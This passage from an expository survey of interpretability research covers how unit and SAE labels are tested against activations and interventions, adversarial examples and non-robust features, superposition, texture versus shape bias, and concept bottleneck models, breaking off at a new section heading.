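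Heap and colleagues sampled 100 units from each SAE, had a language model write explanations of them, and tested the explanations on text with marked tokens. A language model had to use the explanation to distinguish passages where the marked tokens activated the unit from passages where they did not. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. In the smallest, with 70 million, the random networks did noticeably worse.

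As a control, the researchers ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so that "dog" had a different vector at each appearance. The label scores fell nearly to chance. So the method can't find a good label for just anything, but it can find one wherever the same token produces similar activations, and a network with fixed random weights preserves that regularity. If the input x is a sum of a few sparse features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same features z but with different directions.

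A unit in a random network may therefore fire on "dog" and little else, which makes the label "the word *dog*" accurate. Changing the unit would also change the network's output, but that output is useless as a prediction, so the unit doesn't serve any learned task. A high score for how well the label matches the unit's firing doesn't distinguish this unit from one that a trained model relies on.

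SAEs may still find something of value in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim otherwise. They also found a difference between trained and random networks that didn't show up in the label scores. For each unit, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens. In random networks, units tended to fire on one token or a few. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. The researchers call this measure preliminary, since a unit can fire on many tokens without tracking anything abstract.

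Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment by using a trained language model and making part of the SAE random. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. According to the paper's summary, SAEs with random parts scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of how precisely experimenters can edit a model's behaviour through the SAE. So even a test that intervenes on the network can fail to distinguish learned directions from partly random ones, at least when researchers average over many units.

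However, an SAE can learn a lot while its directions keep a cosine of 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong match. The result is good evidence that the scores are insensitive to large errors in a direction, but weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing.

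### What a network loses when a unit is removed

Researchers had started testing use directly by 2018, when they removed units from image classifiers and measured the damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the most important. For each unit, they found the class with the highest average activation, μ_max, and the average activation over all the other classes, μ_rest, and calculated

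selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit with an average activation of 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, and a unit that fires equally on all classes has a selectivity of 0. The researchers then set each unit's activation to zero and recorded how much the network's errors increased.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it did. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units may mislead people about how a network works.

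They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general. A unit that detects ears would have low class selectivity because many animals have ears, yet "ears" could be an excellent label for it. Their result is therefore evidence against equating a unit's importance with its preference for one class, but it doesn't test most labels.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so overall accuracy hides the damage one would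 predict from the label "bed".

Removing a waterfall unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Removing more selective units tended to cause a larger loss on the worst-affected class. Bau and colleagues had labelled units by their overlap with annotated concepts, and this overlap also predicted the loss, but less well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a unit aligned with a concept spreads its contribution over many classes. In an object classifier, removing a unit that responded to signs on a white background hurt accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The classifier could be using a single concept to recognize all three, so damage to several classes doesn't prove that a unit has several meanings.

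The two results are compatible because a network can use a selective unit for what its label describes even if the unit has little effect on average performance. Testing a label by removing the unit therefore requires checking whether performance drops on inputs that contain the concept but not on others, as it does for unit Q in the table above.

Finding no damage is harder to interpret, because another unit may provide the same information. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time picking the one whose removal did the most harm to a chosen class. Removing the five most important units caused a loss of about 28% on that class, and removing the ten most important caused a loss of more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. Unit P might likewise have a backup, and switching off both could reveal a use that switching off P alone does not. The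 result also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more harm than setting them to zero.

Removing a selective unit shows whether a trained network depends on it, but not whether the network needed selective units to learn its task. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), argued that reliance on removing single units might explain why earlier studies had disagreed. They instead trained networks with an added penalty or reward for selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks didn't need class selectivity to perform well, and it sometimes hurt their performance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity does matter for learning in the first epochs (passes through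 the training data). So class-selective units may help a network learn even if the trained network doesn't need them.

### Testing labels by intervention

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons against both when the neurons fire and what the network uses them for. Their observational test checked whether a neuron fires on all texts that refer to the explained concept and on no others. For the interventional test, they treated the explanation as a claim that the neuron carries the concept's influence on the output. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

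Those were early explanations of single neurons, and both the describers and the units have changed since. But a better describer that is still given only activating examples has the same kind of evidence. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such evidence generally can't determine what an intervention will do.

Suppose that two units, a and b, always have the same activation as each other in ordinary text, and that the score for some answer is always twice that activation. The network might compute the score as 2a, 2b or a + b. Both units correlate perfectly with the score in all three cases, so no amount of ordinary text is enough to tell which one the network computes. Setting a to zero on a text where a = b = 1 distinguishes them. The score falls by 2 if the network computes 2a, by 1 if it computes a + b, and not at all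 if it computes 2b.

The proof extends this to any change that moves the activations in a direction along which they never vary in the data. Someone with access to the network can settle the matter by calculating its gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each activation. For a change Δ(H) to the activations H, the expected effect on the output F is approximately

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

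where E is the average over prompts. The approximation is exact for very small changes and can fail for large ones, so Guo and colleagues also made the changes and measured what happened.

In one example, the language model Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that ranked SAE units by how their activations varied with the output put one unit first and another 23rd. Switching off the first unit barely changed the probability, even though it altered the activations four times as much as switching off the 23rd. Switching off the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that unit had been lowering it on this prompt. The researchers chose this example after their main analysis, so it illustrates the gap between a unit's rank and its effect on the answer but doesn't show how common that gap is.

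The main tests covered four combinations of language model and SAE. For units whose removal had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear regression of the output on the unit's activation were right in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. One reason may be that the regression used only the last token, so it predicts no change for a unit that fires only earlier in the prompt.

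Guo and colleagues tested statistical scores rather than descriptions in words, but both are based on when a unit fires. If a unit fires whenever a text mentions Turkey, "Turkey" is a good description of when it fires. But the firing alone doesn't show whether the unit promotes "Turkish", suppresses it or has no effect on it.

Stricter statistics don't show whether the model uses a unit. An SAE has thousands of units, so some will correlate with any given property by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, compared 512 units with synthetic "knockoffs" that had similar correlations with one another but no link of their own to the sentiment of a film review. A unit passed if it was sufficiently more helpful than its knockoff in predicting the sentiment. At a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 units passed. This is a useful guard against coincidence,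 but Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the 129 as genuine computational features. The method never alters the language model, so it can't rule out that a unit carries real information about sentiment that the model ignores.

### Describing a unit by its effect on the output

A label can also describe what the unit does to the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions based on activating inputs often miss this effect. One of their remedies multiplies a unit's direction by the model's *unembedding*, the matrix that converts the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. This gives a list of the tokens that the unit makes more likely. Descriptions that combined input and output evidence did best on both input-based and output-based tests.

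*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) extends the idea to both sides of an SAE unit. A unit has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it then adds to the model's activations. Multiplying the encoder direction by the input embeddings gives the tokens that tend to activate the unit, and multiplying the decoder direction by the unembedding gives the tokens that the unit promotes. One unit in Gemma 2 9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "cold". The method needs no example texts, so it avoids the dataset illusion.

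A single label may have to describe both what switches a unit on and what the unit promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, many units in the early layers have a coherent list of tokens that switch them on, but very few promote a coherent list. The pattern reverses in the late layers, and more than half of the units in the last layer promote a coherent group of tokens. So in this model's early layers, a label is more likely to be informative if it describes when a unit fires, and in the late layers if it describes what the unit promotes.

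To check that the lists reflect real effects, Liu and Deng switched off 100 units with coherent lists in each of several layers. For each unit, they used the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the score of the top token on its list. For comparison, they also switched off a unit without a coherent list that fired at the same place and had a matched size. The unit with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Depending on the layer and model, the median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for units with coherent lists and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison units.

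This is much better evidence of use than a description of activating texts. But it comes from the prompts where the units fire most strongly, so it doesn't show what they contribute at ordinary activation levels. It also applies to a minority of units, since on average about a quarter of the units per layer in the Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens. That share depends on cutoffs the researchers chose. One criterion is that the top tokens have similar spellings, which favours units that promote variants of one word.

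A unit can also affect the output without promoting any particular word. In a language model, each position in the text collects information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. Liu and Deng point out that a unit may change which earlier positions a given position draws on, or how strongly later positions draw on it. Even if the texts that activate such a unit look unrelated and the tokens it promotes form no group, the unit could have one precise function, which a label based on topics would miss.

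### How far better labels help

Some of these failures come from poor descriptions, and better describers can reduce them. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label a unit from its decoder direction alone. They add the direction to the labeling model's activations while it processes a fixed prompt, and the model generates an explanation. Once trained, it can label a new unit without another search through a corpus for example texts.

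However, the method's training labels came from example texts, as did the reference labels in the test. On an early layer, the largest version agreed with the reference for 52% of units in the main test set. On a late layer, with half as much training data, agreement was 27%. The authors acknowledge that agreement with these references can't establish that a label is correct. If late units are better described by what they promote, as in Llama 3.1 8B, some of the disagreement may occur because the new labels are better. The method makes labelling more efficient and may avoid the quirks of a particular dataset, but the results don't yet show that its labels are any better at describing what the network uses a unit for.

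Giving a unit several descriptions, as PRISM does, can account for activations that a single label doesn't cover. But as with the unit for black and brown plumage, the descriptions don't show whether the network uses the described inputs in one way or two.

Some labels are derived from an intervention called steering, which adds a unit's direction to the network's activations. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used models that combine an image network with a language model. They gave the image network a blank white picture, added one SAE direction to its activations, and asked the language model to describe the picture. For comparison, they had the same language model write labels from the five images that activated the unit most, either with the inactive regions hidden or with a heatmap marking the active ones.

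Steering helps avoid labels that name something that only appears alongside what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to branches and most of the pictures of branches have a bird in them, a describer that sees the pictures may label the unit "bird". Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 units for which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active regions. In Gemma 3's image network, labels from heatmaps named an animal for 125 units that responded to the background. Hiding the inactive regions reduced the number of these errors to 23, and steering produced none. Since these were the units with the largest differences, the error is presumably rarer overall.

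Steering alone did worse than example images on most scores. The researchers generated pictures from each label and checked how often they activated the unit more strongly than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, labels from steering succeeded 68% of the time and labels from heatmaps 79%. Steering the network while it processed the example images raised this to 84%, but it also brought back most of the errors about backgrounds, and 116 of the 300 units again got an animal label.

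Even the labels from steering are scored by whether pictures of the labelled concept activate the unit. Steering also adds a strong direction to a blank picture, which is far from the network's normal operation. To find out whether the model uses a unit for branches, an experimenter would have to alter the unit on ordinary photographs and check whether the model's answers about branches change while its answers about birds stay the same.

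## Adversarial examples and predictive patterns that people do not use

An experimenter can also alter the photograph instead of the network. An *adversarial example* is an input changed very slightly so that a model misclassifies it but a person would not. If a change that people can't see alters the network's classification, the network must be responding to something that nobody would have put in a label, but this doesn't show that any particular unit has the wrong label.

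Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported such examples for several image networks. Given an image x and a wrong class l, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the network f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

For every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a hard-to-see change that made the network misclassify it. In AlexNet, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on that scale. Random noise lowers accuracy far less. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy down to 0%. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with other architectures or networks trained on different images, so the weakness isn't specific to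 one network.

The same paper questioned whether single units have any special meaning. Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated individual units with those that most activated random directions in the same layer, and judged by eye that both sets were equally coherent. The stronger conclusion, that units are no better than random directions, hasn't held up in general, as Bau and colleagues showed by rotating AlexNet's axes. Szegedy and colleagues also pointed out that a unit's top images don't show what the network does with inputs almost identical to them, and that point has held up.

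### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples come from patterns that predict the class, rather than from faults where training left the network with an erratic answer.

Their word "feature" covers any function f that takes an image and returns a number, whether or not a network has a unit for it. They scale each f to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *ρ-useful* if

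E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is *γ-robustly useful* if it still predicts the class after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second, even with γ = 0. It predicts the correct class on ordinary data, but a tiny change to the input can reverse its prediction.

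A pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose that each of an image's 10,000 pixels is brighter by 0.02 on average if the image shows a cat and darker by 0.02 if it shows a dog, and that each pixel also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is almost no help. But the noise in the average of all the pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right class 97.7% of the time, and the average's usefulness is 0.89. If an adversary shifts every pixel by 0.04 in the wrong direction, which is small compared with the noise, the sign is wrong 97.7% of the time and the usefulness falls to −0.89.

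To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten classes.
2. They chose a target class for each training photograph and changed the photograph slightly, so that the classifier would answer with the target.
3. They relabelled the changed photograph with the target class. A picture that still plainly showed a dog might now have the label "cat".
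4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and labels.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version they chose each target at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog "cat". They also repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from reduced ImageNet |
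|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more striking, even though the accuracy is lower. In that version, the visible content of a training picture perfectly predicts its label, but the label is always wrong. A network that learned only from the visible content would call every dog in the test a cat and score close to zero. The new classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary photographs of cats.

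These accuracies show how well a network can classify images using the patterns alone, but not how much of the original classifier's 95.3% accuracy depends on them, because that classifier could also use the visible content.

### From brittle patterns to mislabelled units

Ilyas and colleagues drew a conclusion about interpretability. As long as a model relies on non-robust features, they argued, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Applied to the labels of units, the argument would run like this:

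1. Ordinary images contain patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice.
2. Networks trained in the usual way use these patterns.
3. A network can use a pattern only if the pattern affects some of its units.
4. People label units with things that they notice.
5. Therefore, the labels of some units leave out something that the network uses.

The experiment is good evidence for the first two premises, and the third is hard to deny. But a pattern can affect units without affecting any one of them much. Suppose a perturbation changes each of 500 units by 1% of its normal activation, and each change slightly favours "cat". Together, these changes could reverse the network's answer. Each unit's label would still describe its activation almost perfectly, but the labels would not explain the answer.

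The features in this experiment are defined as functions of the input, not as units. A unit's activation is one such function, so a unit can be a non-robust feature. For another of their datasets, Ilyas and colleagues treated the activations in the second-to-last layer as the features that a classifier uses. In the relabelling experiment, they compared training sets by the accuracy of the classifiers trained on them. They did not examine what individual units responded to or compare those responses with labels.

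Even a unit that is a non-robust feature may have an accurate label. Nakkiran (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all ordinary data. A unit could fire on fur and only on fur in every ordinary photograph, and its activation could still jump when someone adds an invisible perturbation. The label "fur" would then have perfect sensitivity and precision on any ordinary test set.

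Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged a related gap in their definitions. If you add a useless but fragile pattern to a robust fur detector, the sum can count as a useful non-robust feature, even though its only predictive part is the fur detector, which has an ordinary name. They replied that their experiment rules this out as the whole explanation, because the new classifier wouldn't have learned to recognise ordinary photographs if the perturbations had changed only the useless part. This is a good defence of the first premise, but it doesn't support the step to units.

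A direct test would start with a labelled unit that an adversarial perturbation activates. The experimenter would hold the unit at its activation for the original picture while the network processes the perturbed one, and check whether the network gives the correct answer again. If it does, the mistake depends on that unit. The experimenter would then have to show that the pattern in the perturbation also drives the unit in ordinary photographs, and that the unit's label doesn't cover that pattern.

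### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published a set of responses to the paper, introduced by *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Two of the responses are relevant to what the relabelling experiment can prove.

One objection is that a new network might learn from faint traces of things that people do recognise. For example, a perturbation towards "plane" might make a picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and the network might learn from the blue. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. That leaves most of the accuracy unexplained, though the true share could be larger. The objection applies less to the fixed-rule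 version, because robust features there point to the wrong class.

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing that a new network can use. The method needs the target classifier f and ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀, trained for the same task from different random starting points. It looks for a small change to x that minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

where L is the loss, t is the target class and y is the correct one. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other networks on the right one. Perturbations made this way fooled f 98.6% of the time but fooled a freshly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time. Standard perturbations of the same size transferred 52.1% of the time.

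Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, and the new classifier learned only the visible content. It gave the correct label for 2.5% of ordinary photographs and the wrong label assigned by the rule for 75.9%.

With standard perturbations, the replication gave less clear results than the original. In one setting, the new classifier gave the correct class 23.7% of the time and followed the rule 40.4% of the time; in another, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. In a reply printed with the comment, Ilyas and colleagues noted that their own classifiers had followed the perturbations more than the visible content. Both sets of results are above chance for the correct class, but which signal a classifier follows more seems to depend on the kind of perturbation.

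The same comment also describes a toy problem with no subtle patterns to find. Every image is either black or white, apart from a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a standard network was trained until it fitted nearly every label, and fitting the wrong ones made it so erratic that a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost all the test images.

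Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that *all* adversarial examples come from predictive patterns, only that some do. That claim still holds, but it means that an adversarial example alone is not evidence of a hidden pattern. A researcher who finds that an invisible change activates a "fur" unit may have found a second pattern that the unit responds to, or just a flaw. To tell which, the researcher would need to test whether the change transfers to other networks or whether a new network can learn from it.

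### Patterns that help only one kind of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful beyond the task that produced them. They reasoned that a truly useful pattern, such as the ones people rely on, should also help a network that learns in a different way. Usefulness for classification alone is weak evidence that a pattern is truly useful, because a network can learn to classify from a meaningless mark if someone stamps the same mark on every picture of a class.

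Li and colleagues started with training images that contained mainly non-robust features. To make one, you take an unrelated picture and adjust it until an ordinary classifier's second-to-last layer responds as it does to, say, a cat. The same procedure gives images with mainly robust features if the classifier has had adversarial training, which uses perturbed images to make a network robust. The researchers trained networks on each set of images in four ways. One was ordinary classification, and the other three used no labels and trained the network to match different versions of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images. A feature set's score is its lowest ratio across the four kinds of training.

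On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained to classify, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

This seriously weakens the idea that classifiers have discovered deep structure in the world that people miss. If they had, we would expect a network that fills in hidden patches to benefit from that structure too. It weakens the argument about explanations much less, because someone who wants to explain a classifier needs to know what it uses, including shortcuts that work only for classifiers. The non-robust features are useful in the sense that they help predict the class after ordinary training, but not in the sense that they help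 with learning in general.

### Interference as an explanation

In a newer account, the perturbations exploit interference between features in superposition, so they needn't contain any hidden pattern. This interference is usually small in ordinary images, but an adversary can deliberately make it add up. Suppose the direction for "cat" has a cosine of 0.1 with the directions of 100 unrelated features. Adding just 0.1 of each feature contributes 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the evidence for "cat", as much as a real cat would.

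In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. When the features were rarer, the network packed more of them in, and its vulnerability generally rose with the number packed. Vulnerability dipped markedly when features shared a dimension in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In one comparison, the average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

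Nobody can measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a proxy. The error was lower for more robust versions of the network, and they couldn't think of an explanation other than less superposition. But robust training might also leave activations that vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis also found that, in the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 SAE units on average, while an image with a strong adversarial perturbation activated 351. A weaker, one-step attack barely changed the number. Strong attacks therefore activate many extra units, as one would expect from interference, but counting them doesn't show which ones caused the wrong answer.

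Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could work out the best attack in advance. Each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network must first compress everything into m numbers, with m smaller than k. If W_e is the matrix that does the compressing and w_j is the direction from which the network reads class j, the most efficient perturbation from class j to class t is

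δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_j)

The perturbation therefore changes the evidence for a third class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with w_t − w_j. Attacks found by a standard search matched this formula with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions stayed at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

The overlap also explained why attacks made for one network can also fool another. When the classes in the training data occurred independently, different networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strong correlations between the classes, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues had taken transfer as a sign that networks learn the same predictive patterns, but it can also arise because networks store the same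 ordinary evidence in the same overlapping way.

The evidence is weaker for real photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common kind of image network, with a narrow layer before the final classification. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how the perturbation would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, with two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89. But accuracy on clean images was only 58.7%, and ten scores that depend on two numbers can hardly move independently. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still worked with ten dimensions, so interference between class directions in the last layer can't be the main reason they succeeded. Interference may still matter in earlier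 layers, which these tests didn't cover. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

The two accounts have different consequences for labels. If a perturbation contains a predictive pattern that people don't notice, a complete description of the network has to include that pattern. If it works through interference, every feature involved might have a good name, but the labels would omit how the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference could explain the relabelling experiment too, because the perturbations would contain mixtures of individually useful pieces. They don't test this, and so far neither paper's experiments explain how a classifier can learn from wrong-looking labels and then recognise ordinary photographs.

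### Texture and shape

Networks may also differ from people in how they use visual properties that people can see and name. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Image networks tended to classify these pictures by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. For years researchers took this as evidence that such networks have a built-in preference for texture.

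Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. CNNs (convolutional neural networks) are the kind of image network that Geirhos and colleagues tested. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out that the "texture" in those pictures also carried colour and bits of outline, and that it filled the background as well as the object. The people in the earlier study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. More basically, a network's choice between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much it depends on either in a normal picture.

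Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that kept edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the altered pictures into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

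| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP's image network | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Older-style networks rely mainly on local shape, and much of the difference from people disappears with better training. In further tests, networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture and those trained on medical images relied more on colour, so how much a network relies on each feature depends partly on the task.

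The comparison between cues isn't entirely even. Burgert and colleagues found that a texture filter with almost the same settings left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Part of the gap between 80% and 28% may therefore reflect how thoroughly they removed each cue. The basic ResNet50 also lost 20% of its accuracy when they reduced texture, while people lost 2%, so it can depend on texture more than people do even if it depends more on another cue.

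None of this is evidence for concepts without names. "Texture", "local shape" and "colour" are ordinary terms, and a unit that responds to a piece of outline can have a good label even if a person would give that outline much less weight. But if a unit's top images are all of dogs, someone may mislabel it "dog" because a person would notice the dog first.

### What people see in the perturbations

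The premise that people don't use the patterns in adversarial perturbations also needs some qualification. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle perturbations designed to fool networks affect people too. An earlier paper, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably anticipate which labels machines would give to adversarial images. But its images included collages and pictures that looked like television static, so that result isn't mainly about tiny changes to photographs.

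The effect is also easy to overstate. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied a lot between participants and images. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, where participants matched a colour in the picture to one of the few available answers. When the experiments controlled for the choice of images, the available answers and similar factors, agreement dropped to near chance.

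People may fail to notice a pattern because it is faint, even if they have a word for it. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), researchers averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same picture. This cancels much of what is peculiar to each network, and in one case it revealed a recognisable frog shape in what had looked like noise. The researchers don't rule out that other parts of the perturbations also matter. But if a unit responds to that faint frog, "frog" is the right label for it, even if it looks wrong to a person checking the label who can't see the frog.

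## Models built from named concepts that use something else

In the methods discussed so far, people or language models labeled units after training by describing what the units had learned. A designer can also choose the labels first and train one unit to match each. If the network must classify from those units alone, their names should explain its answers, but in practice it can still depend on information that none of the names cover.

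### Choosing the concepts first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns an input x into one number for each human-annotated concept. The second part, f, predicts the answer from those numbers, so the output is f(g(x)). One of their models predicts 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then classifies the bird as one of 200 species. Another predicts ten signs of arthritis from a knee X-ray and then grades the severity from 0 to 3.

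This design lets a user correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change the model's number for bone spurs, and f will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the X-ray grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's outputs. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

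error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

where a larger λ gives the concepts more weight. The joint bird model named the wrong species for 19.9% of pictures, against 24.0% with independent training and 17.5% for an ordinary network with no concepts. It also got slightly more of the concepts right than the other two versions did. So joint training seemed to offer readable concepts at little cost. There was one warning sign, though. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight in a joint X-ray model, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

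### How a correct unit can carry extra information

Suppose a classifier must distinguish four equally common bird species using a single concept unit, which outputs the probability that a bird has red wings. The classifier picks the species for which the unit's usual output is closest to its output for the current bird.

| Species | Wings | Output of the "red wing" unit | Classifier's answer | Answer after a user enters the true value (1 or 0) |
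|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bright red | 0.95 | A | A |
| B | Dull red | 0.80 | B | A |
| C | Brown | 0.20 | C | D |
| D | White | 0.05 | D | D |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the unit correctly identifies whether each bird has red wings. Someone who knew only whether the wings were red could name the species half the time, but the classifier is always right because the unit's exact value also reflects the shade of the wings. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. If a user sees that species B has red wings and confirms this by changing the unit's value from 0.80 to 1, the classifier switches from the right answer to a wrong one.

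The label "red wing" has perfect sensitivity and precision here, and the network uses the unit. But it uses the difference between 0.95 and 0.80, which the label doesn't describe. Supervising the unit made its output fall on the correct side of 0.5, but f could still use any other information encoded in the number.

### Accuracy that the concepts can't explain

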